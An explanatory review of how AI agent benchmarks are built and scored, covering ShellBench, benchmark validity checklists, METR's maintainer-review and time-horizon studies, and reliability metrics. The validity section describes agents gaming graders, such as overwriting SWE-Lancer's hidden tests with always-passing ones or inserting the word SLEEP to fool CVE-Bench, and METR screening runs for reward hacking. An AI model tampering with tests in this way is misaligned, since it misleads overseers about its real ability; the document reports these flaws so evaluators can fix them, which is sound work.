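Koc and colleagues began with 10,456,576 requests from users of personal AI assistants who had agreed to share them for research. They converted each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning and used the lists to group similar requests. GPT-6.1 Sol read 100 requests from each of the 250 largest groups, judged 233 groups coherent, and wrote a scenario for each of those.

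Independent developers then turned scenarios into tasks. A developer first built a realistic set of files and apps, which had to pass an automated check and review by two people. The developer then wrote the full task, and a second automated review assessed its difficulty and fairness using trial runs by two models. Finally, two senior reviewers both had to accept the task. Koc and colleagues discarded any task that failed review more than three times, so that developers couldn't keep adjusting a bad task until it passed.

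Across the resulting 100 tasks, the median request is 43 words long and the median workspace holds 188 files, some of them out of date. The topics come from real use, but the workspaces are invented. The score gives every task equal weight, regardless of how often people make that kind of request.

Ten tasks have code tests. The other 90 have rubrics with a total of 721 criteria, 340 on correctness and 381 on safety. The judge is an agent, GPT-6.1 Sol running in the Pi harness. It opens the files that the tested agent created or changed and assesses one criterion at a time, without seeing the reference answer. A run fails if it misses any criterion.

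Koc and colleagues tested 59 of the 60 possible configurations of the twelve models and five harnesses, leaving one out because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would have needed a modified version of Hermes. Each configuration attempted each of the 100 tasks three times at each of three effort levels, which control how much the model reasons, for a total of 53,100 runs. Overall, pass@1 was 44.4%, pass@3 was 61.2% and pass^3 was 28.2%. The difference between pass@3 and pass^3 shows that in 33% of cases, three attempts by the same agent at the same task gave mixed results.

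Agents failed at least one safety criterion in 8,340 runs, or 15.7%. Some of these failures would be costly, such as the duplicate or incorrect payments that 214 of 531 runs recommended on a task about freight charges. Others are closer to omissions. In the tasks chosen for public release, the safety criterion that agents failed most often requires a plan for collecting a child from school, and an answer that doesn't mention the child fails it. Koc and colleagues also count 711 runs as having left no files, and those runs failed every criterion, including the safety ones. Excluding them lowers Gemini 4 Carbon's safety failure rate from 20.6% to 15.8%.

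To check the judge, Koc and colleagues had people regrade a sample of its rulings without seeing its verdicts. The people reached a usable answer on 278 rulings and agreed with the judge on 89.9% of these (Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.75). They confirmed 186 of the judge's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, and on safety criteria only 10 of 17 fails. Under all-or-nothing grading, one mistaken fail makes the whole run fail, so some failed runs probably deserved to pass. Mistaken passes have the opposite effect, and nobody independently graded whole runs to find out which effect is larger. In a separate check, the judge graded 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly and gave 6 of them both a pass and a fail.

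GPT-6.1 Sol also judged its own runs alongside its competitors', which creates a risk of favouritism. Koc and colleagues mention the alternative of using a panel of judges from different model families, which would reduce that risk.

The choice of harness had little effect on average, with mean pass rates ranging from 42.9% in Claude Code to 45.2% in OpenClaw, but it had a large effect on some models. Muse Wonder Full passed 56.0% of runs in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code, where it left no files in 18.9% of runs. If those runs had passed as often as its other Claude Code runs, its score there would have been about 47%, so missing files may explain half of the gap. The ranking of the two leading models also depended on the harness, as GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi but lost by 7.6 in Claude Code.

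### How one criterion decided the dinner task

In ShellBench's restaurant task, agents chose the right restaurant in nearly every run but passed in fewer than a third, which shows how strongly a grading rule can affect a score. In the task, Zainab wants one place where four people can have dinner tonight. One guest can't eat shellfish, another can't eat sesame, and Zainab has to be back online by 8:45. Her 180 files include an old listing that shows Marlowe Bistro as open, but an email from this afternoon explains that a private party has taken it over. Baan Thai has a table, but at the wrong branch. Kesar Kitchen is the right choice because it has confirmed a booking that covers both diets, and a voucher keeps the price within the group's usual spending.

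Zainab also asks for the exact files behind the decision on budget and timing. The rubric requires five sources: the group chat, the calendar entry for her journey, a list of past restaurant bills, the booking confirmation and the voucher list. An answer that omits one source gets the same failing mark as an answer that sends four people to a closed restaurant. This criterion caused most of the failures and made two harnesses look very different. With GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine runs in Codex failed only on the sources, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw.

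Zainab asked for the files and would need them to check the reasoning, so the rule isn't arbitrary. But she didn't say explicitly that there are five, and she would probably have been happy with most of the answers that failed.

Koc and colleagues rescored the benchmark without the criteria on naming sources, and again without those on out-of-date information as well. These are some of the resulting pass rates:

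| Model | All criteria | Without source criteria | Without source and out-of-date criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 70.5% | 74.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 68.0% | 72.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 69.0% | 73.4% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 39.7% | 55.6% | 60.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 31.9% | 38.4% |

The last column is hard to defend as a measure of useful work, since relying on an old listing is a mistake, but it helps show what the score depends on. Pass rates rose by as much as 23 points, while no model moved more than one place in the ranking, so the ranking seems much more stable than the pass rates.

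### Does the task need the ability, and does a pass mean success?

Zhu and colleagues group the faults of agent benchmarks by which of two conditions they violate. Task validity means an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark targets. Outcome validity means the grader gives a pass if and only if the agent has succeeded. They wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist after reviewing 17 benchmarks and earlier reports of faults, then applied it to ten of those benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

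SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, lacked task validity. Its tests sat in a password-protected archive that the agent could reach, and overwriting the files inside didn't require the password. An agent could replace the tests with ones that always pass and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites, had a problem with outcome validity. In one kind of attack, the attacker orders the database to pause and learns something from the delay. The grader only checked the database's log for the word SLEEP, so an agent could pass by including the word in a query that never caused a pause. This flaw overstated performance by 32.5 points until Zhu and colleagues corrected it.

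Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Its airline score is higher than the 35% they quote for an agent built on GPT-4o. In some tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking and refuses, so the correct result is an unchanged database, and an agent that does nothing also passes. An agent that prints the entire database scores slightly higher, 40% and 9.6%, because some tasks only require certain text to appear in the answer. Doing nothing also gives the same result every time, so that agent's pass^k on the airline tasks stays at 38% however large k is.

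Other researchers have found different faults in the same benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues found that one of the harnesses in its official repository gave the agent worked examples from the test itself. They noticed only after paying for the runs and had to discard the results. *ReIn* (2026), a paper on how agents recover from errors in conversation, reports unreliable annotations and keeps only 27 of 50 airline tasks and 71 of 115 retail tasks. Not all of the 67 excluded tasks were faulty, because the paper also excludes tasks that need a human colleague or leave the database unchanged.

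Two simple checks would catch many such faults. An agent that does nothing should score close to zero, and the known correct solution to each task should pass. Of the ten benchmarks on the checklist, only GAIA came with results for a trivial agent, which was a search engine. The shop could run the same checks on its own tests. If a third of its imaginary customers ask for refunds they aren't entitled to, an agent that does nothing would pass those tests unless the grader confirms both that no money moved and that the agent explained the refusal.

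Testers can try to estimate the effect of any faults that remain. Zhu and colleagues do this for BIRD, a benchmark in which agents write database queries, using an error rate of 11.65% in the answer key. If e is the share of wrong keys and p₀ is the measured success rate, they estimate the true rate as e + (1 − 2e)p₀, so a measured 80% becomes 73%. This assumes that a wrong key reverses every verdict, passing wrong answers as well as failing right ones. But a wrong answer would have to match the wrong key to pass, which seems unlikely. If wrong keys only fail right answers, and are spread evenly, the true rate is p₀ / (1 − e), or about 91%. The same error rate can therefore make a score too high or too low, depending on how often wrong keys let wrong answers pass.

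### Whether maintainers would accept the code

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has twice studied whether code that passes its tests is good enough to use. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large public projects, which had taken the original programmers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent passed the programmers' tests, which it couldn't see, in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points).

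METR's staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks and found none that a project could accept as it stood. Of the four that passed the tests, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't properly do what the task required. The reviewers guessed that each passing patch would take 26 minutes to fix, so the agent had done a good part of the work. But the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers, who decide what code to accept, and four patches is a very small sample.

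METR (2026) ran a larger study with four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. It used 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had checked. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They could accept a patch or ask for changes, and METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

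METR also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so experts are inconsistent graders too. Most of the disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted got an adjusted score of 50%.

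After this adjustment, the models' scores from the automated tests were still 24 points higher than their scores from the maintainers. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem. Maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution. The strictness that OpenAI describes therefore doesn't seem to have lowered agents' scores much on these three projects.

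Agents may still be able to write acceptable code despite this gap. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after review. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study is more than a year old. METR found weak evidence that test scores were improving faster than maintainers' acceptance rates, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that had been the best of their time.

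### Cost, harness and effort

A pass rate also leaves out cost. The 21,730 runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000, and Kapoor and colleagues plotted accuracy against cost for each of the nine benchmarks. On eight of them, the most expensive model was off the Pareto frontier, meaning that a cheaper model did at least as well. At the top of the ShellBench ranking, a higher price also brings little gain. A run costs an estimated $1.10 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.19 with GPT-6.1 Sol, so 100 attempts with Astra cost about $91 more and yield roughly one extra success.

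Kapoor and colleagues also report a ninefold difference in cost between two agents whose accuracy on a web benchmark differed by only two points. They attribute this to the harness, but the agents also used different models, which may account for some or all of the difference. In comparisons using the same model, a harness built for the benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 cases on reproducing scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose harness was usually cheaper. Teams should therefore expect a somewhat lower score from a general-purpose harness than from a specialised one.

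More reasoning didn't reliably help either. Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher reasoning effort setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. But on ShellBench, eleven of twelve models did better at their highest setting than at their lowest, with gains from 0.4 points for Muse Wonder Full to 19.1 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The exception, Gemini 4 Carbon, did 4.1 points worse. Kapoor and colleagues tested older models, and their high setting for Claude allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, about 3,000 words. ShellBench also bases each model's score at each setting on at least 1,200 runs, which makes small gains easier to detect. A tester can't assume that the highest setting is worth its price, but can check at fairly low cost by running the same tasks at two settings.

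### What a score allows one to say

In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra running in Codex met every criterion in 64.7% of its attempts at ShellBench's 100 tasks, as judged by GPT-6.1 Sol. This doesn't mean Astra can do 65% of what people ask an assistant to do, because the tasks aren't weighted by how common they are and a different rubric would give a different percentage.

Comparisons between models are more reliable when the gap is large. Astra is clearly better at these tasks than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which averaged 21.1% and trailed far behind in every harness and under every version of the rubric. Astra's 0.6-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 is too small to guide a purchase. Even a large lead applies only to what the grader checks. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality, which the automated tests didn't measure.

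It is harder to judge how far a score carries over to a particular workplace. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) used a language model to screen 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks, and experts checked its reliability. They looked for benchmarks with realistic public-sector tasks that form part of a larger process, and with results that include cost and fairness to different groups of people. No benchmark met all of their criteria. The criteria were demanding, and the researchers didn't consider whether such a benchmark was feasible to build, but most employers would also struggle to find one that meets all their own requirements.

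The shop can still use published scores to narrow a dozen models down to two or three. It would then have to test those on its own returns policy, including gift orders and voucher payments, which public benchmarks probably don't cover.

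## Success against task difficulty

A benchmark's pass rate depends on how many easy tasks its designers included. If they add fifty more, every agent's score rises, although no agent has improved. Plotting success against difficulty largely avoids this problem, because the extra tasks only add points at the easy end of the graph. The plot also shows where an agent's success rate starts to fall, so a tester can use it to predict results on new tasks.

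Plotting success against task difficulty requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the agents themselves. METR uses the time a skilled person needs to complete each task. An online shop could do the same by timing its clerks, who might take three minutes on a simple refund, ten minutes on an order with two vouchers, and two hours on a dispute with a courier. An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which a curve fitted to its results predicts a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

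### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timing, it often uses an expert's estimate.

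METR then chooses a harness for the model by testing on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the model six independent times on each task in the main set. A METR analysis from March 2026 gives eight as the typical number of runs. Reviewers look for runs that passed by reward hacking and check that the agent had enough tokens to finish. After that, every run counts as a pass or a fail.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

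P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's length in human time, and h and b are numbers that METR estimates separately for each agent. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, whether the increase is from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen.

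METR finds the h and b that make the observed results most probable. These values maximise the sum of w(S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)) over all tasks, where S is the share of runs that passed a task and p is the curve's prediction of that share. The weight w is 1 divided by the square root of the number of similar tasks in the suite, so a family of 16 near-identical tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. To get a confidence interval, METR repeats the fit many times on random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs.

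### A worked example

In March 2026, METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, and other figures in the same analysis imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These two values determine the whole curve. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so b × log₂(h/t) equals ln 4, or 1.386. With h at 720 minutes and t at 70, log₂(h/t) is 3.36, which makes b about 0.412.

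A 3-hour task is two halvings below 12 hours, so the formula gives a success rate of 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × 0.412)), or about 70%. The same curve predicts a 40% success rate on a 24-hour task and 98% on a one-minute task.

The same calculation for 99% reliability gives a horizon of 19 seconds, but this estimate is too rough to take literally. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result greatly.

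The shape of the curve also contributes to the odd figure. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. Fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR demonstrated this by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical agent was strictly better than the real one.

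### What a 12-hour horizon does not mean

The 12 hours refer to human working time and don't directly measure how long an agent can run unsupervised. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, partly because they often write code in one go.

METR compares its task timings to the work of someone who is new to the project, such as a recent hire or a freelance contractor, because its tasks come with all the necessary background. An employee who already knows the project might finish much sooner. If an experienced clerk settles a courier dispute in 20 minutes and a newcomer takes two hours, the newcomer's time is the one that corresponds to METR's scale.

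A long task has to be one connected piece of work, such as debugging a system where each repair exposes another fault. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. So an agent that handles 500 quick refund requests in a row hasn't shown that it can do a week-long job.

The horizon applies only to the kinds of task that METR used to measure it. METR has found that horizons in other fields have grown similarly but differ greatly in length, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The shop therefore can't infer an agent's horizon in customer service from a 12-hour horizon in software.

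### From 30 seconds to a working week

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since applied it to models going back to 2019. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of the results: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5.

In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of its suite, which has more tasks. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and the new figures generally fell within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026). Individual estimates still changed, so a reader who compares horizons from different dates needs to check which version they come from. GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, for example, comes from the original suite.

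The larger suite was nearly saturated by the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR needs tasks that an agent fails as well as tasks it passes to locate its horizon, and Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest ones. The confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR warning readers to take the description "extremely noisy" seriously. In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, and METR warned that its suite couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

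METR published a new round of evaluations on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold in a year. The earlier plot showed a doubling about every four months, and the difference is too small to establish that progress has sped up.

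The human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, as Faisal notes, because paying several experts to spend a week or more on each task would be slow and expensive. METR's March analysis found that 80% of its earlier estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. If the new estimates are about as good, a task labelled as 40 hours could easily take a person 10 hours or 160. "A working week" is therefore a rough figure, but it still puts current agents far beyond those of 2025.

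METR also tested work that requires judgment and gives little quick feedback. In one task, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff didn't consider any of them useful. Scores had improved somewhat, with Claude Opus 5.5 reaching "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

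Training is probably part of the explanation. Developers can automatically reward a model for code that passes a test, but they have no such test for a good research question. Feedback during the run may also matter. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, the Institute found that larger token budgets helped most where agents could check their own work, for instance by running code, and barely helped where feedback was missing or slow.

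METR has too few judgment tasks to fit a trend line or estimate a separate horizon for them. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". A tester can conclude that a week-long horizon on checkable work doesn't carry over to judgment tasks, but can't tell how far behind agents are on them.

### Whether failure is equally likely at every step

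The logistic curve describes how success declines as tasks get longer, but it doesn't explain why. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation, in which an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute the task would take a human. A task twice as long then gives the agent twice as many opportunities to fail.

If an agent fails at a constant rate of λ per minute, its probability of completing a task that takes t minutes is exp(−λt). Setting this probability to 50% gives a horizon of ln 2 / λ, and setting it to 80% gives ln 1.25 / λ. The 80% horizon is therefore about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (0.223 / 0.693), whatever the value of λ. The 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, so an agent with a 12-hour half-life should have an 80% horizon of 3 hours 52 minutes.

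For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, Ord's model and the logistic curve from the worked example give quite different predictions:

| Task length | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.9% |
| 70 minutes | 80% | 93% |
| 3 hours | 70% | 84% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 25% |

The gap grows at high reliability. Ord's model puts the 99% horizon at about 10 minutes, compared with 19 seconds on the logistic curve.

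METR's published horizons allow a direct check of the ratio. *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts by tdo (2025), gives the figures for o3 and GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives those for Claude Opus 4.5. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the 80% figure for Mythos Preview.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
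|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 70 min | 0.10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 h | about 4 h | 0.25 |

All five ratios are below 0.32, and two are less than a third of that value. Some of the shortfall comes from METR's methods. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's software made every curve slightly too shallow, which affected the first three rows. Errors in the human timings also flatten the curve.

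These problems don't seem to explain the whole difference. METR also fitted a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/τ)^k), to its data, as Gus Hamilton had done. This curve is the same as Ord's model when k is 1. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the work goes on. After a correction for timing errors, the Weibull horizons for Opus 4.6 were 6 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 14 minutes at 80%. Their ratio of 0.18 implies a k of about 0.66.

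Repeated runs are even harder to reconcile with a single failure rate. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 passed about a third of them on all six attempts and failed about a third on all six. Under Ord's model, it should have had a 40% to 63% chance of passing on each attempt, so all six would have ended the same way on only 3% to 7% of tasks, not roughly two thirds.

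Ord's explanation could still be right about individual tasks if each has its own failure rate. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its average success rate drops to 80% at about 44 minutes because the agent soon starts failing the hard half, but doesn't reach 50% until 4.9 hours because the agent keeps passing the easy half. The ratio of the two times is 0.15, although the failure rate never changes within a task. Mixing different rates always pushes this ratio below 0.32, and all the measured ratios are below 0.32 too.

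Two tasks of equal length can therefore carry very different risks. If the curve predicts a 50% success rate for the courier disputes, the agent may settle nearly all the disputes about late parcels and none of those about damaged ones. Testers would discover this by running the agent a few times on each kind of dispute, but not by estimating the horizon more precisely.

### Criticisms of the measure

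Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are too artificial for the results to be much evidence about real work. He cites differences that METR itself lists: all the tasks are scored automatically, none involve other agents, and few involve scarce resources or severe penalties for a mistake. METR largely agrees. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and its studies of code review, described above, found that maintainers often reject code that passes automated tests. Data from inside AI companies also support his argument. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts agents' success rate at 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and Naam puts the 80% horizon at Google at about nine minutes.

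Witkin goes further, writing that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. This is fair as a warning against using the graph to predict job losses. But the graph does provide useful information about software tasks with clear success criteria, and a company with many such tasks can use it to decide which models to try.

He also objects that the human sample is small and comes largely from METR's peers. METR replies to a similar question by describing its contractors' qualifications, which doesn't show whether they are typical. It has been more forthcoming about noise, estimating that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest recorded times are especially likely to be overestimates, because an unusually slow attempt can place a task among the longest. METR tried to correct for this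 by adding artificial noise to the data, measuring the effect and extrapolating backwards. The correction cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by between 25% and 40%, although METR couldn't rule out a much larger or smaller effect.

Excluding failed human attempts pushes the estimate down instead. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a task that most people failed can look short if one person finished it quickly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Nobody has established how these corrections would combine, so the hours are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

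The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Version 1.1 has about 230 tasks, of which METR has published 34. When METR left those out, the horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. So few tasks are long enough to challenge the agent that a few can change the result a lot.

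The growth rate is much more robust than the horizons. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, no variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%. This is because an error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every agent's horizon, leaving the trend unchanged. An error that varies with difficulty could distort the trend. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look too short, and the true growth would be faster than the graph shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data.

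*How to game the METR plot* raises the more basic objection that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from assuming a logistic curve. METR has answered questions about the trend by showing that an exponential fits the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend. That doesn't really meet the objection, because all three trends are fitted to horizons that METR had already calculated with the logistic curve.

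The objection is partly right. When task length is measured in doublings, steady gains in pass rate become exponential gains in hours. With the slope from the worked example, doubling an agent's horizon raises its success rate at any given task length by at most about 10 percentage points. A doubled horizon may therefore mean only a modest improvement on the tasks people want done. But the formula doesn't guarantee that models will keep making those steady gains in pass rate.

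The harness and the token budget affect the horizon as they affect any score. METR chooses among several harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, to suit each model, so two points on its graph may differ in harness as well as model. The budget particularly affects long tasks. The AI Security Institute found, across 211 METR tasks and 78 of its own, that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on a one-hour task and billions on a one-week task. None of the models it tested could complete a 20-hour cyber task with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who sets the same budget for every task may therefore see success fall with task length and wrongly attribute the fall to the agent's ability. METR guards against this by checking that agents have enough tokens, and the shop would need a similar check.

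### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

METR acknowledges in its March analysis that the time a task takes a human is a very imperfect proxy for how difficult it is for a model. The alternative is to describe each task by what it requires, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) does.

One method rates each question on 18 scales, which cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, several fields of knowledge, and features of the task such as how unusual it is. A language model assigns the ratings, from 0 upwards, using a written rubric for each scale. One scale, called volume, rises with the time a competent person would need, so it captures much of what METR measures.

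The researchers then tested 15 language models on 63 kinds of task and plotted each model's success against the ratings. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, so it is a counterpart of h. This gives each model a set of abilities instead of a single horizon, which can suggest why the model fails.

In the shop, a plain refund and a refund on a gift order might each take a clerk three minutes, so they would be at the same point on a time-horizon plot. But the gift order involves two people, and the agent has to work out that the recipient may not know the price and shouldn't learn it from the refund. A scale for reasoning about what others know would separate the two tasks. If the agent also failed other tasks rated high on that scale, difficulty with this kind of reasoning could plausibly explain its trouble with gift orders.

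Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the ratings and past results to predict success on individual questions. It did better than predictors that used the text of the questions, including a fine-tuned language model, and its advantage was clearest on kinds of task and whole benchmarks that it hadn't seen in training. A buyer with an unfamiliar workload also needs predictions for tasks outside the training data. In a comparable test of METR's curve, analysts left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted its results from the rest. The best predictions came from a version that gave all models the same slope, which suggests that METR's data are too sparse to estimate even two numbers well for each agent.

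However, the evidence for demand scales comes from language models answering questions, and an agent can also fail by losing track of its progress or misusing a tool. Somebody would have to write scales for those demands and test whether they predict success. Estimating 18 abilities also takes far more tasks than estimating a slope and a horizon, and most shops won't have that many. A simpler start would be to have clerks rate each kind of request on three or four features, such as its length, the number of rules that apply and how often it comes up, and see which feature best separates the agent's failures from its successes.

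## Reliability across repeated runs and changed conditions

Suppose the shop tests two agents on the same 100 customer requests, and each succeeds 80% of the time. Agent A always handles the same 80 requests correctly and fails the other 20. Agent B has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any request. If the shop runs the test only once, the two agents look about equally good.

Running each request five times shows the difference between the two agents. Agent A passes the same 80 requests every time, so its pass^5 is 80%. Agent B has an 80% chance of passing each request on each run, so its pass^5 is 0.8^5, or about 33%. If the 20 requests that Agent A fails have something recognisable in common, the shop can send those to its staff and use the agent for the rest. It can't do that with Agent B, because any request may fail.

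Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with a score called outcome consistency. Each task scores (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of the agent's runs at that task that succeed, and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. Agent A scores 1, while Agent B's score approaches 0.36 as the number of runs per task grows. With only five runs per task, Agent B would score 0.49 on average.

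### Twelve metrics on four dimensions

Outcome consistency is one of the twelve metrics in Rabanser and colleagues' proposed profile. They found four recurring concerns in how industries such as aviation and nuclear power treat reliability. Consistency is whether a system does the same thing under the same conditions, and robustness is whether it still works when conditions change. Predictability is whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail. Safety, in their narrow sense, is how often it breaks rules and how serious the consequences are. The metrics cover ordinary variation and accidental faults but not deliberate attacks, which the researchers leave to red-teaming.

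| Dimension | Metric | What the tester does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Runs each task five times | Average of (2p̂ − 1)² |
| Consistency | Choice of actions | Compares how often each type of action occurs in different runs | 1 − average difference between runs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Counts the edits that turn one run's action list into another's | 1 − average of edits ÷ length of the longer list |
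| Consistency | Resources | Records cost, time and number of calls | exp(−average of standard deviation ÷ mean) |
| Robustness | Faults | Injects tool errors with a probability of 20% per call | Accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Robustness | Formats | Renames fields and changes date and time formats | Accuracy with changes ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Robustness | Wording | Gives the task in five other wordings | Accuracy with rewording ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
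| Predictability | Calibration | Asks the agent afterwards how confident it is, from 0 to 100 | 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Uses the same answers | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success got the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | Uses the same answers | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)² |
| Safety | Compliance | Has an LLM judge look for broken rules in the trace | Share of tasks with no violation |
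| Safety | Harm | Has the judge rate severity, weighted 0.25, 0.5 or 1 | 1 − average weight of the worst violation, over tasks that have one |

Princeton's *Methodology*, a page by the same team, calculates calibration by sorting confidence into ten equal bands. Its discrimination score counts a tie as half, so an agent whose confidence carries no information scores 0.5.

The rewordings imitate hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The format changes are ones a software update might bring, such as renaming the field "flight_number" to "flightNumber" or changing 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM.

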